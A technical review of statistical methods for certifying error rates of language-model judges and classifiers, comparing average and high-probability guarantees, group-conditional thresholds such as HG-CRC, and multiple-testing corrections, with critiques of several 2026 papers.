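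A rule like the one in *SCOPE* should therefore come close to its average target when confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, but it lacks the unconditional guarantee claimed in the paper's theorem.

### What an average allows

Even a correct guarantee on average would allow an individual user's error rate to exceed the tolerance. In a hypothetical example, 100 teams each draw their own calibration set, choose a threshold at a tolerance of 10%, and apply it to 1,000 new comparisons.

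| Teams | Accepted per team | Wrong per team | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 400 | 28 | 7% |
| 40 | 600 | 78 | 13% |

Together the teams accept 48,000 verdicts, and 4,800 of them (10%) are wrong. But 40 of the 100 teams have a threshold whose error rate exceeds the tolerance. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.05 would allow only about five such teams.

Published experiments show the same pattern. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal risk control on images of gut polyps, with a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels that a model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%. The method still worked as intended, since it limits only the mean.

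*Conformal Risk Control*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, gives a guarantee "in expectation", which it contrasts with the high-probability guarantees of earlier methods. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that this expectation is over the calibration data as well as the test point. The related-work section of *SCOPE* credits *Conformal Risk Control* with a stronger result, keeping the error rate on accepted items below a limit "with high probability". That guarantee for accept-or-defer rules comes from *Learn then Test*, which has the same two lead authors as *Conformal Risk Control*.

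### Asking in both orders

*SCOPE* also introduces an uncertainty score, designed for a known weakness of judges that compare responses: many favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second. The system therefore prompts the judge twice, with the two responses in opposite orders. Each time it reads off the probability that the judge prefers response A, wherever A stands, and it averages the two values. The verdict is the response with the higher average. The uncertainty is the entropy of the average p:

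s = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

It is highest, at 0.693, when p is one half.

If a judge prefers A with probability 0.95 when A comes first and 0.93 when A comes second, the average is 0.94 and the uncertainty is 0.23. If the second probability is only 0.15, the judge mostly followed the position. The average is then 0.55 and the uncertainty 0.69, so the system will probably defer, even though the judge's answer looked very confident when A came first. The entropy formula doesn't affect the ranking, because sorting by the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the average, gives the same order.

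The benefit varied between judges. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, the chance that a right verdict ranked above a wrong one rose from 70.4% to 77.7% for Qwen2.5-14B but only from 74.1% to 74.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. The second prompt can also correct the verdict, and on RewardBench, another collection of preferences, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 75.7% to 80.7%.

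Computing the score doubles the number of model calls and requires the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. The score also removes only position bias, so a judge that prefers longer answers will prefer them in both orders and look confident each time.

### What the experiments measured

The main experiments used four open models from 2024 as judges and three benchmarks, each with 2,000 human-labelled comparisons and no ties. Each of 1,000 random splits used half the comparisons for calibration and half for testing. The table shows results at α = 10%. Each cell gives coverage, with the mean error rate among accepted verdicts in brackets, first for a simple baseline and then for *SCOPE*.

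| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.2% (11.6%) → 24.6% (9.7%) | 43.0% (10.1%) → 59.4% (9.9%) | 29.7% (10.3%) → 43.0% (9.9%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.6% (12.4%) → 50.4% (9.8%) | 82.7% (10.1%) → 89.2% (9.9%) | 53.0% (11.4%) → 46.6% (9.7%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.6% (10.3%) → 50.2% (9.9%) | 95.7% (10.1%) → 98.3% (9.8%) | 53.2% (10.2%) → 55.1% (9.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.6% (10.2%) → 54.3% (9.8%) | 87.2% (10.1%) → 93.5% (9.9%) | 56.5% (10.1%) → 58.3% (9.9%) |

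All twelve mean error rates for the new method lie between 9.7% and 9.9%. Coverage on RewardBench is high mainly because the benchmark is easy. When Qwen2.5-32B judged each pair in both orders, it was wrong on only 10.6% of all comparisons there, so the system had to drop very few to reach a 10% error rate. On MT-Bench, the same judge covered half of the comparisons.

According to the abstract, the method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as the baseline. That ratio comes from Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, where coverage rose from 10.2% to 24.6%. In the other eleven comparisons, the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.4. The baseline chose its threshold from the observed calibration error with no correction, so it had no guarantee, either on average or with high probability, and its mean error was above 10% in every comparison.

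The baseline also used a different score, the judge's probability from a single prompt. The gain in coverage must come from the two-order prompting, because the calibration rule cannot produce it. For the same verdicts and scores, any threshold with (w + 1)/m ≤ α also has w/m ≤ α, so the corrected rule never accepts more than the uncorrected one. The missing correction also doesn't explain the baseline's mean error of 12.4% with Qwen2.5-14B, because one extra error among about 566 accepted verdicts adds less than 0.2 percentage points. The new method's low errors are probably also due in large part to its better score.

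Results for individual splits varied widely around the means. For Skywork-Critic, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to compare responses, the mean error on MT-Bench was 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, between 45% and 50% of splits exceeded the tolerance. Part of the spread is noise from the test half, but because the mean is so close to the tolerance, the true error rate must also have exceeded it in a large share of splits. *Trust or Escalate*, by comparison, met its targets in about nine runs out of ten.

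The method was robust to random mistakes in the calibration labels, but its coverage fell sharply. When the experimenters flipped 5% of the labels, a threshold could pass only if its true error rate was about 5.6% or less, because most flips turn right verdicts into apparent errors. The measured error rates were 4.6% to 5.6%, consistent with this limit, and coverage for Qwen2.5-14B on RewardBench fell from 89% to 67%. With 15% of labels flipped, coverage fell to zero. Systematic mistakes could instead make the threshold too lenient. For example, if the annotators share the judge's preference for long answers, some wrong verdicts count as right.

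Error rates exceeded the limit when thresholds calibrated on RewardBench were applied to other benchmarks, reaching 16% to 19% on MT-Bench and 15% to 20% on Chatbot Arena.

### Do exact bounds waste coverage?

*SCOPE* criticises Clopper–Pearson bounds and fixed-sequence testing for meeting the tolerance by rejecting a large share of items. On MT-Bench, its version of *Trust or Escalate* covered 17% to 23% of comparisons, while its own method covered 25% to 54%. But that version measured confidence by a majority vote among five simulated annotators. Such a vote can take only three values, so in effect the test could accept only unanimous verdicts. The original *Trust or Escalate* averages probabilities, which gives a much finer scale. The two methods compared therefore differ in their confidence scores as well as their guarantees.

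*LEC* offers a cleaner comparison because it changes only the calibration rule and keeps the score the same. It tests models' own answers to TriviaQA questions, with no judge choosing between them, over 500 random splits. At a tolerance of 10%, the average-based rule accepted 60% of Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers, and a Clopper–Pearson rule accepted 52%. For Qwen2.5-14B at a tolerance of 5%, the shares were 72% and 62%. Wang and colleagues, too, call the exact bounds overly conservative.

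The average-based rule gets its extra coverage by giving up protection against an unlucky calibration sample. Among 1,000 accepted verdicts at a tolerance of 10%, it allows 99 errors, while the exact test at δ = 0.05 allows 84, even for a single threshold fixed in advance. A threshold with a true error rate of 11% would pass the average-based rule in about 14% of samples and the exact test in fewer than 1%. The exact test's lower coverage is wasteful only if the user does not need this protection.

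Which guarantee suits a user depends on how often they calibrate. A company that recalibrates hundreds of judges every month, and cares about the total number of wrong verdicts, can let lucky and unlucky calibration sets offset each other. A guarantee on average is sensible there, and the extra coverage is useful, provided the scores rank verdicts well. Someone who calibrates one judge and relies on it for a year, or who publishes an error limit for a particular system, has only one calibration set. An average over sets they will never collect gives them little assurance, so the high-probability guarantee is worth the lost coverage.

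### Testing items instead of thresholds

I-CALM and *Trust or Escalate* correct for testing multiple candidate thresholds. Conformal selection, which Jin and Candès introduced in 2023, instead corrects for testing multiple new items. The null hypothesis for each item is that its verdict is wrong, and the system accepts the verdict if it can reject that hypothesis.

The p-value compares the new item with the judge's known mistakes. If w of the n calibration verdicts are wrong and have at least the new item's confidence, the p-value is

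p = (w + 1) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means the judge was rarely this confident when it was wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values of the N new verdicts from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/N, and accepts the first k verdicts.

Suppose the tolerance is 5% and there are 200 new answers to judge, using the same 1,000 labelled quiz answers as before. Of the labelled answers with a confidence of at least 0.90, 12 were wrong, so every new answer with at least that confidence has a p-value of 0.013 or less. If there are 80 such new answers, the limit for the 80th is 0.05 × 80/200 = 0.020, and the procedure accepts them all. A new answer with a confidence of exactly 0.80 has a p-value of 0.031. If it ranks 120th, its limit is 0.030, so it narrowly fails.

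Dividing the condition by k/N shows how close it is to the rule in *SCOPE*:

[(w + 1) / (n + 1)] / (k / N) ≤ α

The numerator estimates the share of items that the system would accept and get wrong. The denominator is coverage, which here comes from the new batch instead of the calibration set. For a batch of one, the condition becomes p ≤ α, which is conformal risk control for the share of accepted errors among all items.

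The procedure controls the false discovery rate in its original sense, which is the share of accepted verdicts in a batch that are wrong, counted as zero if the system accepts none, averaged over batches and calibration sets. *SCOPE* uses the same name for expected errors divided by expected acceptances. The two can differ greatly. The judge with uninformative confidence got a threshold in about 16% of draws and was then wrong on 20% of accepted verdicts. The other draws count as zero, so its false discovery rate in the original sense is about 3% for large batches, well within the tolerance of 10%, while its expected errors divided by expected acceptances is still 20%.

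This affects how to read the experiments, because an error rate averaged over random splits resembles the original definition. *LEC* uses "FDR" in its graphs to mean the observed share of errors among accepted answers, and its formula counts a split without acceptances as zero. The results in *SCOPE* appear to follow the same convention. On JudgeBench, a harder benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B had a mean error of 5.2% at a tolerance of 10%, but it covered only 2.3% of comparisons. Many splits probably accepted nothing, which would lower the mean, so the 5.2% figure does not establish that accepted verdicts were wrong at most 10% of the time.

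*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applies conformal selection to the outputs of large general-purpose models. The method uses reference outputs with known labels to train a predictor of whether an output meets the user's criterion, then selects new outputs whose scores exceed a data-dependent threshold. On average, at least the chosen share of the selected outputs meets the criterion. This suits a user with a finished batch, such as several thousand generated summaries, who wants to release some and send the rest for review. It is less convenient for verdicts that arrive one at a time, because the decision to accept an item depends on the rest of its batch.

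## One threshold for unlike groups: hierarchical calibration

*SCOPE* averages the error rate over calibration sets. All the procedures described so far also average over items, so the overall error rate can be acceptable even if the judge is often wrong on one group of items.

### How an easy group hides a hard one

Suppose a judge grades answers to easy and hard questions, and the system uses a global threshold, one confidence cut-off for every item. Of the accepted verdicts, 80% concern easy questions and have an error rate of 1%. The other 20% concern hard questions and have an error rate of 20%. The pooled rate is

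0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%

With a tolerance of 5% and a large enough calibration set, the Clopper–Pearson bound also correctly falls below 5%. But a fifth of the accepted verdicts come from a group with an error rate of 20%, four times the limit. A user who needs the limit to hold for hard questions too can rely on only four fifths of the apparent coverage.

The guarantee holds here, but only on average across the groups. It assumes that future items come in the same mix as the calibration items, and it can fail if they don't. The error rate would exceed the 5% limit if hard questions supplied more than about 21% of the accepted verdicts, and it would reach 10.5% if they supplied half.

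Limiting the error rate within each group solves both problems. The overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so if each of them is below 5%, the overall rate is too, whatever the mix of groups. The limit still fails if the judge starts to err more often within a group.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, documented the problem in image and text classifiers. They formed groups from the correct label and a misleading cue, such as a negation word in a pair of sentences. On all five of their data sets, a stricter threshold raised average accuracy but helped the worst group less than the others, or harmed it. On MultiNLI, where a model decides how two sentences relate logically, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% cut the error rate from 35% to 25% in the worst group and from 23% to 5% in the second worst. On CelebA,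 where a model identifies hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold became stricter, because the model's more confident answers for that group were more often wrong.

Their remedy was group DRO, a training method that brings the groups to similar accuracy before any abstention. After this training, stricter thresholds improved accuracy in every group. The method needs group labels during training, and users of a commercial judge usually cannot retrain it, but they can still calibrate by group.

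### A separate threshold for each group

Group-conditional calibration, also called Mondrian calibration, applies the same threshold rule separately to each group's labelled items. The system must be able to identify an item's group without knowing the right answer, so items can be grouped by subject or language but not by whether the judge gets them right.

If each of G groups gets its own test at level δ, the chance of certifying an unsafe threshold in at least one group can be as high as Gδ. To get a guarantee that holds in all groups at once, the user applies a Bonferroni correction and tests each group at δ/G. This is in addition to any correction for the thresholds tried within a group.

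Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, offers both corrections in a study of values that the language model Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from 800 receipts. Only 49% of the 13,859 values were right. Gurram divided them into three groups by how clearly each value can be located in the receipt's text. A bare "2", for example, counts as poorly located because it matches many places. Within each group, the procedure tests 15 candidate thresholds with exact binomial tests and corrects for all 15. At a tolerance of 10% with δ applied to each group, it certified 17.1% coverage, with an average error rate of 6.8%. That calculation treats values from the same receipt as independent, and allowing for their dependence lowers coverage to 14.0%.

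Separate thresholds can thus increase certified coverage when the pooled errors are too frequent for any useful threshold to pass, because they isolate a group in which the model is accurate enough. But the gain disappeared when other models read the same receipts. On two sets of documents where more values were correct, a pooled threshold gave higher coverage, because splitting the documents into groups left fewer labels for each threshold and brought too little benefit to make up for that.

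### HG-CRC: a tree of groups

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) arranges groups in a tree so that items from a small group can fall back on a larger one. The paper tests the method, HG-CRC, on models' own answers to multiple-choice questions, not on a judge's verdicts. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to the option it chose.

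The root of the tree contains all items. The next level divides them into domains, such as school subjects, and each domain splits into easy, medium and hard questions. The procedure calibrates a separate threshold for each node, at level δ divided by the number of nodes. At each node, it computes the Clopper–Pearson bound for 100 candidate thresholds and takes the loosest one whose bound is within the tolerance. If none qualifies, the node remains uncertified.

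The system first checks a new item at the most specific node that contains it. If that node is certified and the confidence clears the node's threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise it repeats the check at the parent node, and it abstains if the check fails at every node on the way to the root.

This routing changes which items a parent decides. Suppose a parent group has 200 labelled items with 10 errors, or 5%, and the nodes below it accept 120 of them with 1 error. The parent decides only the remaining 80, which contain 9 errors, or 11%. Calibrating the parent on all 200 items would make its threshold too lenient. The procedure therefore works upwards from the most specific nodes and calibrates each parent on the items its descendants leave undecided.

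Which items remain depends on the thresholds lower down. In the split version, each level of the tree has its own part of the calibration data, so the lower thresholds come from different items. The version that Salem and colleagues used in their experiments, called in-sample, reuses the whole calibration set at every level. A parent's remaining items then depend on thresholds fitted to the same labels, and the guarantee needs an extra allowance. The chance that some node breaks the tolerance is at most

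δ + (number of nodes) × ε

Here ε is the probability that adding one item to the calibration data would change the decision on a new item. Salem and colleagues estimated it by leaving out one calibration item at a time. The mean was below 1%, but the maximum on their smaller data set was about 0.34. With five nodes, an ε of 1% raises the permitted failure probability from 5% to 10%. An ε of 0.34 raises it to 1.75, which sets no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. The mean is the more relevant figure under this definition of ε, but it is an estimate and not a proven limit.

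The split version avoids the allowance but has modestly lower coverage. In 200 paired trials on the same data set, the drop was 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they exceeded the tolerance in these trials.

### What the proof leaves out

The published proof has a gap even for the split version, because it corrects for the number of nodes but not for the 100 thresholds searched within each one. The Clopper–Pearson bound holds for a threshold fixed in advance, but HG-CRC tests 100 thresholds on the same data and takes the loosest that passes. Adding candidates to the grid can only leave the selected threshold unchanged or make it looser, so Salem and colleagues are wrong to argue that a finer grid "can only tighten the selected threshold".

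*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the missing step in a comparison method that uses a single group. That method tests 20 fixed candidate thresholds at δ/20 each, then takes the largest that passes. The table applies the same correction to a tree of five nodes, using HG-CRC's tolerance of 10% and δ of 0.05. The last column assumes a threshold that accepts 195 labelled items, a third of the calibration set in the main experiment.

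| Correction | Level of each test | Fewest error-free items that can pass | Errors allowed in 195 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 29 | 12 |
| Five nodes (HG-CRC) | 0.01 | 44 | 9 |
| Five nodes, 20 thresholds each | 0.0005 | 73 | 6 |
| Five nodes, 100 thresholds each | 0.0001 | 88 | 5 |

Fixed-sequence testing within each node would avoid the stricter levels, because every test in a node could run at 0.01. The 9 allowed errors would then be valid.

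The table also shows that Salem and colleagues' minimum node size of 30 calibration items is too low. At a level of 0.01, even 30 items without an error give an upper bound of 14.2%, so a node of that size cannot be certified at a 10% tolerance. It would need at least 44 items, all accepted and all correct. Thirty items are enough only when the tree has a single node, where the bound is 9.5%. Keeping uncertifiable nodes also makes the test stricter for the rest, because each one adds to the number of nodes.

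The fallback weakens the group guarantee in another way. The proof limits a parent's average error rate over all the items it receives, which may come from several groups. Suppose a group of hard questions is too small to certify, and its items reach the parent along with leftovers from an easier group. The parent may then accept a mix like the one at the start of this section, with 4.8% errors overall and 20% among the hard questions. The hard group exceeds the limit even though every node meets its own. To guarantee a limit for every named group, the system has to abstain on items from uncertified groups instead of passing them to the parent.

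### What happened on ARC

The main experiments used ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions from school tests. Each of 500 trials randomly assigned half of the questions to calibration and half to testing. The data had no subject labels, so the domain level of the tree duplicated the root, and questions were divided only by difficulty. The table compares one global threshold with HG-CRC at a tolerance of 10%.

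| Model | Global: coverage | Global: mean error | Global: trials above 10% | HG-CRC: coverage | HG-CRC: mean error | HG-CRC: trials above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

For Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, HG-CRC never exceeded the tolerance in 500 trials, but it reduced coverage by 37 and 22 points respectively. Salem and colleagues note that zero in 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The trials also all re-divide the same 1,172 questions, so they do not show how the result would vary with new questions.

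The measured error rate under the global threshold exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials, although δ was 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to a loose bound on a small calibration set, but a loose bound makes a procedure more cautious, so it cannot cause extra violations. The uncorrected search over 100 thresholds may have contributed. Noise in the test half could also produce such a rate by itself, since even a valid procedure can show violations in about 12% of trials when the two halves are equal in size.

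These columns count trials in which the overall error rate exceeded 10%, so they don't show how individual groups fared. The paper also reports that the worst group's excess over the 10% tolerance was zero for HG-CRC, and concludes that every certified group stayed within the limit in every trial. But when the models answer every question, the reported worst-group excess is exactly the overall error rate minus 10 points. It is 2.6 points for Qwen3-4B (12.6% overall), 7.6 for Llama-3.1-8B (17.6%) and 12.3 for Gemma-3-4B (22.3%). The calculation apparently treated all of ARC as one group, which casts doubt on the measure.

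A later comparison in the same paper does use the difficulty groups. With HG-CRC, the group that most often exceeded the 10% error limit did so in 1.0% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 2.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.4% for Gemma-3-4B. With the global threshold, the corresponding rates were 70% to 96%, counting trials both with and without a change in the mix. The pooled error rate had hidden how often a single group exceeded the limit.

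### When the mix changes

In another experiment, Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a set that was half hard and only 17% easy. They compared the global threshold with separate thresholds for the three groups, without using the tree or the correction over nodes. The widely quoted result that a global threshold fails in up to 47% of trials comes from this comparison, not from the one with HG-CRC above.

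The experiment was partly circular, because it defined hard questions as the third on which the model itself was least confident. Shifting the test set towards hard questions therefore shifted it towards low confidence, which may strain a confidence threshold by construction. Salem and colleagues repeated the experiment using another model's confidence to measure difficulty. The table gives the share of trials in which the overall error rate exceeded 10%.

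| Model | Own confidence: global | Own confidence: separate | Other model's confidence: global | Other model's confidence: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

The failure persisted with the second measure, so the circular definition does not explain it. Separate thresholds worked well for two models but left Gemma-3-4B above 5% in both versions.

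Group thresholds do not protect against changes within a group. Salem and colleagues calibrated a global threshold with Qwen3-4B's usual prompt, then kept that threshold when they asked the model to reason step by step. The error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Recalibrating with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7% but cut coverage from 67% to 36%.

### Does the tree protect groups, or does caution?

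HG-CRC accepts far fewer answers than the global threshold, which by itself lowers the error rate. To separate this effect from that of the grouping, Salem and colleagues tightened the global threshold until it accepted as many test questions as HG-CRC, and the difference almost vanished. With an unchanged mix, the error rate in the worst difficulty group exceeded 10% in 1.0%, 2.0% and 2.4% of trials for the three models, nearly the same as with HG-CRC. With a changed mix, only Gemma-3-4B showed a visible difference, 8.6% against 5.4%.

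The definition of the groups largely explains this. If difficulty means the model's own confidence, the easy, medium and hard groups are three bands on one scale. Accepting the whole top band and the upper part of the middle band is then equivalent to using a single threshold. The coverage of about 48% for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B fits this pattern. Separate thresholds can make a real difference only when answers with the same confidence have different error rates in different groups, as they might if the groups were subjects or languages.

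The tightened threshold was not a usable alternative, because finding it required running HG-CRC first. But a user can search directly for one threshold that is safe in every group by testing thresholds from strict to loose, as in fixed-sequence testing, and certifying each one only if every group passes its own test at the full δ. At the first threshold that is unsafe for some group, that group passes with probability at most δ, so no correction over groups is necessary. However, the worst group determines the threshold for all groups. Each group also needs enough accepted items to pass its test, which at a tolerance of 10% means at least 29 even if none are errors.

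HG-CRC's own correction reduced coverage moderately. Without it, coverage for Qwen3-4B rose from 47.8% to 58.4% and the mean error from 1.8% to 2.6%. The correction therefore accounts for about 11 of the 37 percentage points of coverage lost, and the group thresholds and the calibration on leftover items account for the rest. The overall error rate did not exceed 10% in any trial with either version. This does not show that the correction is unnecessary, because the overall rate was far below the limit in both versions.

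Salem and colleagues tested the method with real subjects (57, by their count) on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions with ten answer options. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B got more than 56% of the questions wrong, and under HG-CRC they abstained on almost every question. Llama-3.1-8B answered 9.1% of the questions under the global threshold and 2.7% under the tree. Its worst group still exceeded the tolerance by 1.4 points, which Salem and colleagues attribute to too few calibration questions per node.

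Removing the correction on MMLU-Pro raised the share of trials above 10% from 0.6% to 14.0%. An increase is expected with so many nodes, but coverage was between 0.1% and 1.8%, so a few wrong answers could determine whether a trial exceeded 10%.

### Groups among a judge's verdicts

Studies of language-model judges confirm that error rates differ between groups, although none of the studies below certifies an accepted-error rate for each group. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) reports a judge that passed an overall test on 485 tasks. Its choices matched the benchmark's preferences about 82% of the time under a strict rubric, averaged over six subsets, but in only 58 of 154 calls (38%) on the subset about following precise instructions. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) proposes reporting a judge's accuracy separately for eight conditions, including factual errors, omissions and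 response order, because judges with similar overall accuracy can fail for different reasons.

*CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) tested judges calibrated in one domain and then used in another. Instead of accepting or deferring a verdict, its method outputs a set of possible labels: "right", "wrong" or both. The sets were meant to contain the true label at least 90% of the time. Across 336 transfers with eight judges and seven domains, sets from ordinary calibration contained it 88.2% of the time on average and fell short of 90% in 128 transfers.

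The remedy estimates how common each group is before and after the change, and allows for uncertainty in those estimates. It reduced the failures to 48 and raised the average to 96.2%. But the sets then contained an average of 1.87 of the two labels, so at most about 13% of items got a single label, and a person would have to judge the rest. As with HG-CRC, much of the protection came from caution. In a separate test with artificially changed mixes, ordinary calibration with a stricter target had 16 failures and the new method had 13, with sets of about the same size.

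A threshold chosen on English items may be too lenient in other languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared 25 models on parallel items in English and 13 other languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average but confidence fell by only 1.8, and thresholds set for 95% accuracy in English did not maintain that accuracy in the other languages.

Groups can also differ mainly in coverage. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 short requests in each of 51 languages to three commercial classifiers and accepted every classification with a confidence of at least 0.9. The error rate among accepted requests was at most 8.2% in every language. But one classifier, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, covered 59% of the requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. When each language had its own threshold, fitted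 to an error rate of 5%, English coverage was still 17 to 19 percentage points above the average of the other languages.

Those fitted thresholds had no confidence bound, and their error rate on new items exceeded 5% in about half of the combinations of language and data split. Yao and colleagues also tried fixed-sequence testing for each language. It needed at least 300 labels per language to certify a threshold in more than half of the combinations, and it reached that share for only two of the three classifiers.

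A judge can behave similarly across languages. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) used a language model to check the work of AI agents on translated tasks. On search tasks, its agreement with human labels was at least 0.958 in all eleven languages, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement. The largest drop in agreement from English was two verdicts out of 97. Here, a separate threshold for each language would have split the labels into smaller sets for little benefit.

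A system can set separate thresholds for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, as the MAPIE example did, because it always knows which verdict the judge gave. It cannot set a separate threshold for a group defined by the verdict the judge should have given, because only the labels identify that group. One such group is the claims on which the panel in *Cherry-pick Override* should have declined to take a side.

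### How finely can a user divide the items?

Dividing the groups further makes the items within each group more alike but leaves fewer labels per group. With a tolerance of 5% and δ = 0.05, certifying one group requires at least 59 error-free verdicts. Certifying ten groups together requires at least 104 per group, or 1,040 in total, and certifying a hundred requires at least 149 per group, or 14,900 in total. If the system accepts 27% of items in a language, getting 59 accepted verdicts takes about 219 labels. That language needs about 504 labels if the guarantee has to hold for 51 languages at once.

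The extreme case is a separate guarantee for every individual input. Texts rarely repeat, so the calibration set usually contains no labelled copy of the next item. Unless we assume that similar items have similar error rates, the other labels cannot rule out that the judge is wrong on this one. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), by Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, discusses the corresponding result for methods that predict a number with an interval. If the guarantee must hold at every input and for every distribution, the intervals have infinite expected length whenever the inputs vary continuously. The equivalent for a judge is to defer nearly every item.

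If we assume that error rates change smoothly from one input to the next, nearby examples provide evidence, and the guarantee can hold approximately in large samples. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) uses an intermediate approach for language models' answers, in which the user chooses a limited set of prompt features and the threshold varies with them. The target is a guarantee that holds under every non-negative weighting of prompts that those features can express. Separate groups are the special case in which each feature is 1 for prompts in one group and 0 for all others.

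## Choosing among whole decision rules with dependent data: the HUMAINE audit

The candidates so far have been confidence thresholds, but the same tests can choose among whole decision rules that use no confidence score. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies them this way. Its rules use the scores that a person, not a language-model judge, gives on several criteria, and either pick a winner or defer.

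The scores come from HUMAINE, a collection of chatbot comparisons that Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. Each participant talked to two anonymous models side by side on a topic of their own choice. They then picked the better model, or called a tie, on each of four criteria: task performance; communication style; fluidity of the interaction; and trust, ethics and safety. Finally, they named an overall winner or called a tie. A rule uses only the four criterion scores to predict the overall winner.

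### Seven rules and a 2.5% limit

If one response wins on some criteria and loses on others, the overall winner depends on how heavily each criterion is weighted. The seven rules differ in which of these conflicts they decide.

Four rules only count the criteria each response wins and loses. E.25 picks the response that wins more criteria than it loses, while E.50, E.75 and E1.00 require a lead of two, three and four criteria respectively. Strict Pareto picks a response that is better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

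The symmetric partial rule lets each criterion weigh from 0.20 to 0.40, with the weights summing to 1, and names a winner only if every such weighting gives the same winner. It therefore also names a winner when three criteria oppose one, because the three together weigh at least 0.60. If two criteria oppose one and the fourth is tied, it defers, because the two could together weigh 0.40, the same as the one. The safety-protective rule lets the trust, ethics and safety criterion weigh up to 0.55, so it also defers when that criterion alone opposes the other three.

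In the main test, an error is a pick that contradicts the participant's overall winner, and comparisons the participant called an overall tie do not count. A second, stricter loss treats any pick on such a tie as an error. The tolerance is 2.5% for both losses, with a family-wise error rate of 5%. Pan and colleagues calibrated on 21,044 comparisons from an earlier release of the data and evaluated on 30,425 from a later one. The table shows results for the main test, with a Bonferroni correction for seven rules.

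| Rule | Calibration errors | Upper bound | Evaluation coverage | Evaluation error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1.00 | 0 of 3,820 | 0.13% | 17.3% | 0% |
| E.75 | 0 of 8,138 | 0.06% | 37.4% | 0% |
| E.50 | 74 of 13,734 | 0.71% | 65.3% | 0.4% |
| Strict Pareto | 173 of 15,543 | 1.34% | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Safety-protective | 192 of 15,961 | 1.43% | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Symmetric partial | 199 of 16,140 | 1.46% | 80.5% | 1.0% |
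| E.25 | 404 of 17,621 | 2.58% | 87.8% | 1.9% |

Pan and colleagues grouped the rules into four libraries. Each contains E.25, E.50 and E.75 plus one of the other four rules, and the procedure selects the rule with the highest calibration coverage among those that pass. Because E.25 fails, the procedure selects E.50 in one library and strict Pareto, the symmetric partial rule and the safety-protective rule in the other three.

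The error rates are low partly because the criterion scores and the overall verdict come from the same person. On MultiPref, a data set with four raters per comparison, Pan and colleagues replaced each rater's criterion scores with the average of the other three raters' scores. Strict Pareto's disagreement with the rater's overall verdict then rose from 0.6% to 28.8% on the same 2,707 comparisons. A system that gets its criterion scores from a language model would therefore need its own calibration.

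### Holm's procedure

Bonferroni tests every rule at δ/M, even when most of the M rules pass easily. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that the level can rise as rules pass. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and tests the smallest at δ/M, the next at δ/(M − 1), and so on up to δ for the last. It stops at the first failure. The table applies both corrections to five invented p-values with δ = 0.05.

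| Rule | p-value | Bonferroni level | Bonferroni result | Holm level | Holm result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0.01 | certified | 0.01 | certified |
| B | 0.008 | 0.01 | certified | 0.0125 | certified |
| C | 0.014 | 0.01 | fails | 0.0167 | certified |
| D | 0.030 | 0.01 | fails | 0.025 | fails, testing stops |
| E | 0.040 | 0.01 | fails | – | not tested |

Holm's procedure certifies C, which Bonferroni does not. Holm's procedure does not certify E, although E's p-value is below 0.05, the threshold that would have applied at the last step.

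Any rule that passes Bonferroni also passes Holm. Its p-value and all smaller p-values are at most δ/M, and every Holm level is at least δ/M. The search therefore reaches the rule and certifies it.

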